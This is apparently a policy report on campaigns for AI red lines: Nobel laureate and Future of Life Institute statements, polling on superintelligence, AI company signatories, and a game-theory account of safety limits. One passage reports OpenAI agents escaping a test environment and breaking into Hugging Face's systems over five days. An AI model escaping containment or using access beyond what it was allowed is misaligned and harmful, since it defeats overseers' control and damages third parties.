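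The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) contains one flat prohibition on AI in nuclear forces: no automated system should make the final decision to launch. This is narrower than the Global Call's example, which also covers other critical command decisions. Under the Assembly's wording, software could still interpret satellite images and alert a president to incoming missiles. Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary general, named this use as one of the greatest risks in an interview with Dumont. The participants addressed it less directly. Besides the treaty against "reckless integration", they asked nuclear states to review their safeguards against manipulation by AI, give leaders more time to decide, and stop planning to launch on warning of an attack.

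On AI in general, the participants wanted developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models depart from them. They opposed fully automated self-improvement by AI systems unless people can monitor and halt it. They also asked governments and companies to make a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier development possible through shared verification and evaluations. Other passages cover job losses, education, a digital commons and the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

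The text is so broad that each participant can draw a different demand from it. IPPNW's own report is mainly about abolishing nuclear weapons. In it, board chair Ruth Mitchell argues that the integration of AI into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed", which seems to leave little purpose for a treaty to limit it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) considers the declaration a useful start but less specific than the Chicago declaration. It recommends smaller steps that need no treaty, such as hotlines for AI incidents and notice of military exercises that involve autonomous systems.

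Clarke reported that on 29 July, thirteen days after the ceremony, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. Some of their companies had staff in Rome. But the letter arose from the companies' own progress towards automating AI research, and its organisers had probably started well before the assembly, given the number of signatures. Clarke, whose account was published in September, named no government that had taken up the nuclear treaty.

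### Experiments on whether endorsements persuade

Psychologists have studied messages about scientific agreement more than letters from laureates. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, an experiment with 1,104 Americans, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) found that people who came to see more agreement among climate scientists also believed more strongly in climate change. They proposed that such beliefs lead to support for action.

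The last step found little support in a much larger test. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read one of three texts: a message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, the same message with an added line that 88 per cent call it a crisis, or an unrelated text. The 97 per cent message raised estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put a typical reader above about 68 per cent of the control group. Belief in climate change and its human cause rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and worry by 0.05. Support for public action changed by a negligible 0.02. Adding the line about a crisis made no further difference.

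A campaign for red lines should expect even less from a single message. It has no figure like 97 per cent to quote, and it aims to win support for action, which the climate message failed to do. The volunteers were also mostly university graduates, who read the message once.

Endorsements can also do harm. In October 2020 the scientific journal Nature backed Joe Biden for US president. In summer 2021, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for the experiment in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half of them read a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new page design. The table gives the effects in standard deviations for the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Trump.

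| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Requests for Nature's article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

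Among Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement, 37 per cent asked for the vaccine article; seeing it cut that share by 14 percentage points. The journal therefore lost readers it needed in a pandemic, while hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate. Zhang did not measure how long the damage lasted.

Backing a candidate is much more partisan than asking for a treaty. Zhang cites an earlier American experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. The Global Call is more like that case. But the comparison is weaker once a political party takes a side, and President Trump's rejection of international control over AI may already have made support for red lines look like opposition to him.

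The choice of messenger matters. In *Endorsements vs. information*, a study of COVID-19 vaccine endorsements, about two thirds of Americans in the control group intended to get vaccinated. An endorsement from Trump in October 2020 lowered that share by 9 points and widened the gap between the parties. One from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is some reason to choose Bengio over a former politician to address a sceptical audience. Timing also matters a great deal, because many Republicans later came to hate Fauci.

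There is little evidence specific to AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those new to the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while a fifth of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and attending a talk and discussion is very different from seeing a prominent person's name on a statement.

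All these researchers studied members of the public, but campaigns recruit laureates mostly to reach ministers and their staff. An endorsement could get a red line onto a minister's agenda without changing any voter's mind, but the experiments did not test for this.

### Objections to relying on eminent people

Critics object that laureates speak outside their field. Of the nine individual Nobel laureates on the Global Call's list, only Hinton and John Hopfield won for work on neural networks. The objection is fair when the letter makes a forecast, since Jennifer Doudna's signature adds nothing to the evidence that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". The objection is weaker when the question is what risk to accept, because no field has special authority on that question, and Doudna has spent years on a version of it as a co-developer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A campaign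 can address the objection by sending a laureate to a meeting alongside someone who can answer technical questions.

The shortage of people in office is more serious. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website profiles 65 people, of whom eight hold a government or parliamentary post and none is a serving minister. Serving politicians will sign a text that they have helped to shape, as the call for control of frontier AI showed in September 2026, when 22 leaders, most of them in office, put their names to it. Organisers can answer that a minister rarely signs a private letter, because it might commit the government. The few legislators on the Global Call's list may be more useful than their fame suggests, because a legislator, unlike Robinson, can introduce a bill. Scott Wiener wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament.

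Letters also lose force with repetition. Laureates issued warnings about nuclear weapons at Mainau in 2024, in Chicago in 2025 and in Rome in 2026. In Chicago they asked the United States and Russia to immediately start negotiating a successor to their last arms reduction treaty, CBS News reported. A year later IPPNW's co-founder, James Muller, noted that the two countries had no arms control treaty in place. At the Rome ceremony the physicist David Gross said that the suggestions were simple and that people had heard them before, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. Većkalov and colleagues found that their message worked less well on people who already knew it, so a sixth such letter will probably have less effect on a journalist or diplomat who has read five.

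Repeating an appeal can be worthwhile if each text gives the reader something new to decide, but the Chicago declaration did not make its requests easy to identify. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) counts nine recommendations in it, UChicago News counts 13 calls to action, and the Nobel Laureate Assembly's own website has 14. They may simply have grouped the items differently, but officials should not have to reconcile the counts to learn what the laureates asked for.

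Some eminent scientists disagree, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI will threaten human existence. Većkalov and colleagues cite research in which even a little visible dissent weakened a consensus message. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. That does not show who is right, because people who worry about a danger have more reason to read about it, and LeCun is hardly ignorant of AI. A campaign does better not to claim a consensus. The Global Call's letter refers to "many experts", which stays true however many others disagree.

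### Who works and who lends a name

The best evidence is what someone does after the launch without the organisers arranging it. Gross and the astronomer Brian Schmidt, both physics laureates, first suggested the Chicago assembly with the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025). All three were still publicly promoting the effort in Rome a year later. Bengio had helped to draft the Beijing red lines eighteen months before the Global Call. Public criticism can also be a good sign because it can show that someone has read the text closely, as when Gary Marcus objected to a single word in the letter.

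A laureate or former leader who only lends their name typically gives one quotation for the press release and cannot tell a reporter which red line matters most. Their support is still useful on launch day, but the organisers should not plan a two-year negotiation around it.

Organisers can find out early what each person is willing to do by asking for one definite task with a date, such as giving evidence to a parliamentary committee or telephoning a particular minister. The obvious task for a former president is to ask their country's foreign minister to co-sponsor a resolution, and to report back on the answer. Even a refusal helps if it comes with a reason, because the organisers then know what to change or argue against.

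## Recruiting signatories from opposed political camps

The Global Call's organisers recruited politicians mostly from the centre-left and the Greens. A month after the Call's launch, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 and 2023 letters, published a much shorter text. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

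### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is a single 30-word sentence. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Most scientists would have to agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there would have to be "strong public buy-in".

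In a paragraph above the sentence, the institute lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction and says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. The idea is that a senator or general who is privately worried may stay silent for fear of being the only one, but will speak once it is obvious that others are worried too.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 prominent signatories at the launch. Anyone could sign, which the Global Call did not allow. The total passed 15,000 on the first day and almost reached 65,000 by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as its 2023 letter gathered. Some came through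 partners; an earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition with the campaign group Ekō.

### Who signed, and for what reasons

In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind the 2023 one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

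| Camp | Some of those who signed |
|---|---|
| American right | Steve Bannon; Glenn Beck, founder of Blaze Media |
| American left and centre | Susan Rice; Don Beyer, a serving Democratic congressman |
| Military and national security | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama; Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official |
| Religion | The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI |
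| Entertainment | Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am |
| Science | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu |

Most of the prominent signatories are American, with some from Britain, Canada, Ireland, Italy and Israel. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds two from China: Andrew Yao, who had also signed the Global Call, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Yao's signature matters more than most because, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes, he belongs to the leadership of China's AI safety institute, though he signed as an individual.

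*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the institute's launch release, quotes several people on why they signed. Moore thinks that building superintelligent machines would be immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson fears for human dignity. Wolfsthal worries that a technology as lethal as humanity could escape human control, and Russell cites the chance of extinction that developers themselves admit. Gordon-Levitt complains about companies that "groom our kids" and sell advertising, which has little to do with superintelligence. The one-sentence demand includes no reasons, so the signatories didn't have to agree on why they supported it.

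The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people who disagree about principles agree on a result. His main examples are court rulings, where the judges disagree about the theory but the outcome is clear. The statement, by contrast, leaves much of the outcome open as well. Signing it also required little sacrifice, since a bishop or a retired admiral is not developing superintelligence and the text does not restrict the AI tools people already use.

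Critics found the famous names distracting. Headlines from AFP, Bloomberg (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and Transformer (*Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*) put celebrities first. Futurism's *Steves Unite* objected that the letter omits the harms chatbots and image generators already cause. It also noted that company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman had not signed, though Altman had signed the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, which requested no specific action.

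The organisers are unapologetic about the mix of signatories, and their newsletter lists coverage from Fox to The Guardian. The approach has merit because each signatory reaches their own audience. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the statement to its readers in neutral terms, which it probably would not have done for a letter signed only by computer scientists.

### What the sentence leaves open

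No institution is responsible for declaring that scientists agree, so a government could appoint a friendly panel and lift the prohibition early. If every eminent sceptic had to be convinced, the prohibition might never end. "Public buy-in" is just as vague, because the text does not specify which country's public counts or how to measure its opinion.

The launch release also defines superintelligence differently from the statement's page, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks rather than "essentially all". A developer could meet the first definition years before the second. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained, so a ban on *development* would have to rely on something an inspector can check beforehand, such as the training run's computing power or method.

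The institute has since turned to a more immediate target, recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In September 2026 Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to halt it. Four days later Brakel (2026), in *Statement*, urged immediate pressure on companies to limit it, and in November the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A method is easier to look for than a level of intelligence, but experts at the Athens Roundtable had already thought that any limit on recursive self-improvement would look arbitrary.

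Signatories disagree on whether they asked for a ban. Russell said in the release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's newsletter, however, had "Ban" in its headline a few days later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi and signed the statement, collected the early arguments about enforcement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The most serious critic was Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Ball argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that preventing this would require a global body with almost unchecked power. He thought any honest description of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called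 the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander added that a vague statement can first establish that many people care, and detailed plans can follow. Another respondent pointed out that governments ban unsafe technologies all the time without creating a world authority.

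Tegmark's comparison with child labour bans works for the definition but not for enforcement. A country that banned child labour protected its own children even if its neighbours did nothing, but banning superintelligence alone would not protect a country in this way. Ball probably exaggerates the power a global body would need, since the chemical weapons inspectorate has never governed anyone. But the organisers' text offered no alternative, and two of their critics had White House experience.

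### What the polls asked

The institute released the statement with a survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks and many researchers' belief that it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI.

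Transformer reported that 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute, but Transformer's breakdown is more careful than the institute's own release, which describes the whole 64 per cent as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, although nearly half of them said superhuman AI should never be developed.

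Tegmark went further and claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which found that 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95 per cent include people with no opinion and roughly 11 per cent who were content to leave development to normal business.

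Opinions were also less firm than the headline figures suggest. Among respondents who knew least about AI, 39 per cent supported unrestricted development, but the group's two most popular options were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Some of them probably agreed with whatever proposal they were shown. Respondents who knew more were more supportive of restrictions, but the knowledge test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so it partly measured whether someone already accepted the campaign's warnings.

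A second survey, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), presented the statement's demand, nearly verbatim and with both conditions, to 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. Sixty-nine per cent agreed and 9 per cent disagreed. The survey also asked voters to choose between a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, children are safe and companies are held accountable for harm, and one in which progress is fast and decisions are left to markets. Eighty-nine per cent of Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump voters chose the first, but the wording made the second hard to choose.

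A few months before the statement, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that about 67 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent were against and the rest were unsure. Such a pause could end with an act of Congress, so the proposal is milder than the institute's. Still, the similar result suggests that the institute's wording did not create the support.

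None of these questions covered a treaty or what the United States should do if China went ahead. The Bryson Gillette survey offers indirect evidence, but it is mixed. International scientific organisations were among respondents' top choices to decide whether and how anyone develops superhuman AI, but 59 per cent thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

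In March 2026 the alliance published a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) says that the declaration's supporters wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. One of its 33 principles repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with both conditions. Another rejects AI designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These limits are close to the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing.

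Most of the other principles concern ordinary life and business. The signatories want companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts, label AI-generated content and stop building products that make children emotionally dependent. They oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and legal personhood for machines, and want criminal penalties for some executives. These principles largely address Futurism's complaint about present harms. They also gave trade unions, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a reason to join alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

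Each added demand could have driven somebody away, but Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore and Kim all endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and its website still listed them in May 2026. The organisers made this easier by asking signatories to agree only "with the spirit of" the principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a note that the parts on liability and competition need more work. A union organiser and a free-market conservative can both accept that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", but they would probably disagree about a tax to achieve it. The alliance has therefore lasted as a shared endorsement of general principles. A bill that fixes who pays when an AI system causes harm would test it more severely.

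The length of the list means little. CeSIA, from the Global Call, appears twice, and the entries also include a sports photography website and several people's names in place of organisations.

Since then the organisers and their partners have addressed each camp separately. The institute is working with the administration of Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Ekō, on its own page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, asks people to sign against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Few of Bannon's listeners would find that page appealing, but the separate appeals do no damage as long as both audiences are signing the same text.

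### An American alliance and an international agreement

Neither the statement nor the declaration mentions a treaty, any other country or the United Nations. Though nobody has published the drafting discussions, these omissions were probably meant partly to help recruit the American right, where many people distrust international bodies. But the Center for AI Safety has since called for a "global slowdown through international agreements" in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, its petition with popular video creators.

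Foreign diplomats can fairly object that the alliance claims to speak for humanity while it polls only Americans and advertises in places like Iowa and Maine. The organisers can point to Robinson, Yao and Zhang, and to the newer Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the institute co-founded. The coalition has more than fifty member organisations on four continents and plans to work with countries other than the United States and China. But Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, responded to the results of American midterm elections by declaring that the movement was winning.

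Support from both parties has not softened the White House's position. At the launch, Transformer noted that one senior official had recently dismissed existential risk from AI and another had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Eleven months later, President Trump rejected any international scheme at the UN. That same week, Aguirre set out measures that each country could take alone: licensing AI, imposing liability, halting the most dangerous capabilities, and barring unsafe companies from its market.

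An international campaign needs the support of American conservatives because the United States can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting consent. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 29 Republicans in favour. Two years later it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, with hardly any Republican support, although polls had found large majorities for the treaty.

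The alliance has probably not brought an agreement any closer yet. There is little sign that it has done harm either, since the president would surely have objected to global control anyway. It has assembled the kind of people whose support a Senate vote would need, but it has not asked them whether they would accept a treaty. Some who signed a one-sentence statement against superintelligence would refuse a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

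## Recruiting people who work at AI companies

Foreign inspectors in American data centres would check the work of a handful of companies. Several senior people at those companies have signed the Global Call. Most of them presumably hold shares in their employers, so organisers need to decide how far they can rely on these signatures.

### Who has signed, and in what capacity

| Appeal | Signatories from AI companies | Capacity |
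|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Heads of their companies, signing in their own names |
| Global Call, 2025 | Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Ian Goodfellow (Google DeepMind), Peter Norvig (Google), Jason Clinton (Anthropic) | Individuals |
| Global Call, 2025 | Z.ai, a Chinese developer | Company |
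| Employees' letter, February 2026 | More than a thousand staff, most of them at Google and the rest at OpenAI | Employees addressing their own employers |

The extinction statement was 22 words long and called only for making the risk a global priority, which is probably why the heads of three rival laboratories could all sign it. None of the three is among the people profiled on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website. The website does not say whom the organisers asked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three declined or were never invited. If they declined, one likely reason is that a chief executive who demands enforceable prohibitions within fifteen months comes close to announcing company policy, while a chief scientist can still claim to speak privately.

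The organisers presented the signatories they had as favourably as they could. The launch release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Zaremba, Goodfellow and Clinton under "industry leaders and executives", although Goodfellow is a senior researcher. It omits Pachocki, who probably has more say than any of them over what a laboratory builds, but he may have signed later.

Z.ai is the only major commercial developer that signed as a company. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it under the name Zhipu, and it had already signed on to the promises that AI companies made in Seoul. Its signature suggests that officials in Beijing did not object. But Z.ai had less to lose by signing than OpenAI would have had, because Z.ai's models trail the best American ones, and a limit on the most capable models would hold back its rivals first.

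The employees' letter came out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the two "red lines" that Amodei explains in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company (Ma, 2026), and the administration designated it a supply-chain risk. Shortly before that order, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to hold the same two lines. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which worked only while nobody knew where the others stood. Signatories could stay anonymous once the organisers had verified where they worked.

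Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained the same two limits. Critics said the wording allowed any lawful use, and OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms a few days later. The letter may have contributed to that change, but it did not keep the companies united.

### What three executives asked the Security Council for

In September 2026 France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists four speakers: Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In July, agents from Altman's company, OpenAI, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they took about 17,600 actions over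 five days.

Altman wanted common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI had published its proposal for such standards two days before the Security Council briefing (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The company wanted the United States to lead the effort (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*), but President Trump had turned down any such role the day before the briefing.

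Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026). Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he also proposed shared testing standards and a way to report serious incidents. Delangue joined Altman and Amodei in calling for international cooperation, common tests and better disclosure, according to a summary that Aguirre published the next day.

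Most of this is risk management, since testing standards and reporting rules don't forbid developers from building anything. Amodei's ban comes closest to a red line, but it would mainly restrict people who want to make biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited states from making them by any method since 1975. A version that restricted Anthropic would forbid the release of any model that could substantially help someone build such a weapon. Chinese and Western scientists proposed something close to this in Beijing in 2024.

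Altman also endorsed a much stricter principle, under which no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. If a regulator judged that case, the principle would be a red line on behaviour nearly as demanding as the rules for nuclear power stations. But Altman offered it as a principle for companies to follow, and common tests and incident reports would not enforce it. Bengio, by contrast, asked for licensing, which would let a government refuse permission.

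### Testimony, public relations or a request to be bound

People usually give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it. Pachocki's signature can be read as informed testimony of this kind, because his career depends on frontier models and he has agreed that some uses or behaviours should be off limits. But the Global Call doesn't specify any red lines, so nobody at OpenAI could know how much the signature would harm the company. An engineer's support for a ban on a product the company was about to release would carry more weight.

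A more cynical reading is that warning about a product's power also advertises it. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had validated the behaviour. The executives did little to dispel the suspicion. Altman mentioned that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and Amodei claimed that his company had the industry's best record on preventing these risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A company that expects regulation anyway may also want to help write it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

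Executives may also be asking governments to impose limits on them and their rivals alike. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein describes Anthropic as urging its rivals towards AI arms control.

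It can make sense to ask for a limit that a company could adopt on its own, because the company might wait for the reason shown in the table. Two firms each decide whether to keep a safety limit. Each pair of numbers gives Firm A's result first and then Firm B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Firm B keeps the limit | Firm B ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
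| **Firm A ignores it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both firms would rather share a limit, which is worth 3 to each, than race, which is worth 2 to each. But Firm A does better by ignoring the limit whatever Firm B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Firm B keeps the limit, and 2 instead of 1 if Firm B ignores it. Firm B faces the same choice, so both ignore the limit and race.

A promise between the two firms would not help, since each would gain by breaking it, but a penalty could. Suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*, measured on the same scale as the firms' results. A firm gains 1 by ignoring the limit, but the average penalty is *qF*, so both firms keep the limit once *qF* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, more than the difference between the best and the worst result.

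Some executives may fear the race so much that they would rather share a limit than win alone. In that case the 3s and 4s change places, and each firm will keep the limit if it trusts the other to do the same. Inspection would then be enough, without heavy penalties. Campaigners should ask company signatories which situation they think they are in, because the answer affects how strong a treaty has to be.

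In February, Anthropic lost its government business after holding to a position alone, and a competitor signed a contract. That same month, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short, arguing that it made little sense to stop while competitors continued.

Firms outside an agreement make the problem harder. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Z.ai's signature matters for this reason, although one company cannot speak for its Chinese competitors. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that privately agree to build less may be breaking it. Open Magazine reported an American antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under the headline "AI Safety or Collusion?".

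Bengio told the Council that the race was "not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and did not believe it was locked into a race. If so, OpenAI needs a treaty less than the table implies. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government, and said their appeal was otherwise just "another bid for regulatory capture". ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace.

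Sacks's test is not entirely fair. In the table, a company that sincerely wants a shared limit also refuses to stop alone, so refusing is not evidence of insincerity. A better test is whether the company does things that a sincere one could do without falling behind.

### Four tests

A company's lobbying shows what it asks for when few people are watching. In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman proposed to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable models. That June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had meanwhile been lobbying the European Union not to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. This record fits the cynical reading best, though an executive can honestly change position as competition increases.

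Support for a particular bill is harder to fake than support for regulation in general. In 2024 Scott Wiener, the California senator who later signed the Global Call, proposed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to test them for severe risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and later concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported the bill before the governor vetoed it. Their signatures are better evidence of conviction than those on the Global Call, because they backed specific duties and many of the employees did so against their employer's position.

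Anthropic has since gone further. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in an essay on his website that the lighter measures of earlier years "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". In September the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block unsafe models (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). She also wanted to stop sales of the best chips to China, but that is weak evidence of sincerity because other companies would bear the cost. Campaigners can now ask Anthropic whether it would support a bill that let a regulator delay Anthropic's next model.

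Both companies have done best on the test of outside verification. Amodei promised in the September essay to give external evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic announced that it had admitted six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangements carry a real risk for the companies, because the evaluators could find something embarrassing. But each company chose its own evaluators, and neither arrangement lets an outsider stop a release.

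Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is on the Global Call's list, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

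The Global Call's website still lists Pachocki and Clinton with their company posts, which is reassuring, but a company loses little by letting senior people sign such a general letter. Its treatment of a junior engineer who testifies for a bill it opposes would be more informative. Californian law now protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but signing an open letter is not such a report. Organisers should therefore offer verified anonymity, as the February letter did, and make sure signatories get legal advice before they sign.

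By all four tests, Anthropic seems to want governments to impose binding rules on it and its rivals, though it has wavered on slowing down alone. OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret because its requests have changed with the political climate.

Employees have the most influence when the company needs them and their request is specific. In 2018, several thousand Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in 2025, which suggests that commitments won by employees need legal backing to last.

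### What company names can do to a coalition

Some NGOs will not work alongside AI companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI, a joint body of companies and NGOs, in 2020 because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed how the companies behaved. Access Now also wanted to ban some uses of facial recognition outright, which several corporate members would not accept. Aguirre expressed similar distrust in a statement after the Security Council briefing, welcoming calls for pacing but arguing that the companies "cannot be trusted to self-regulate".

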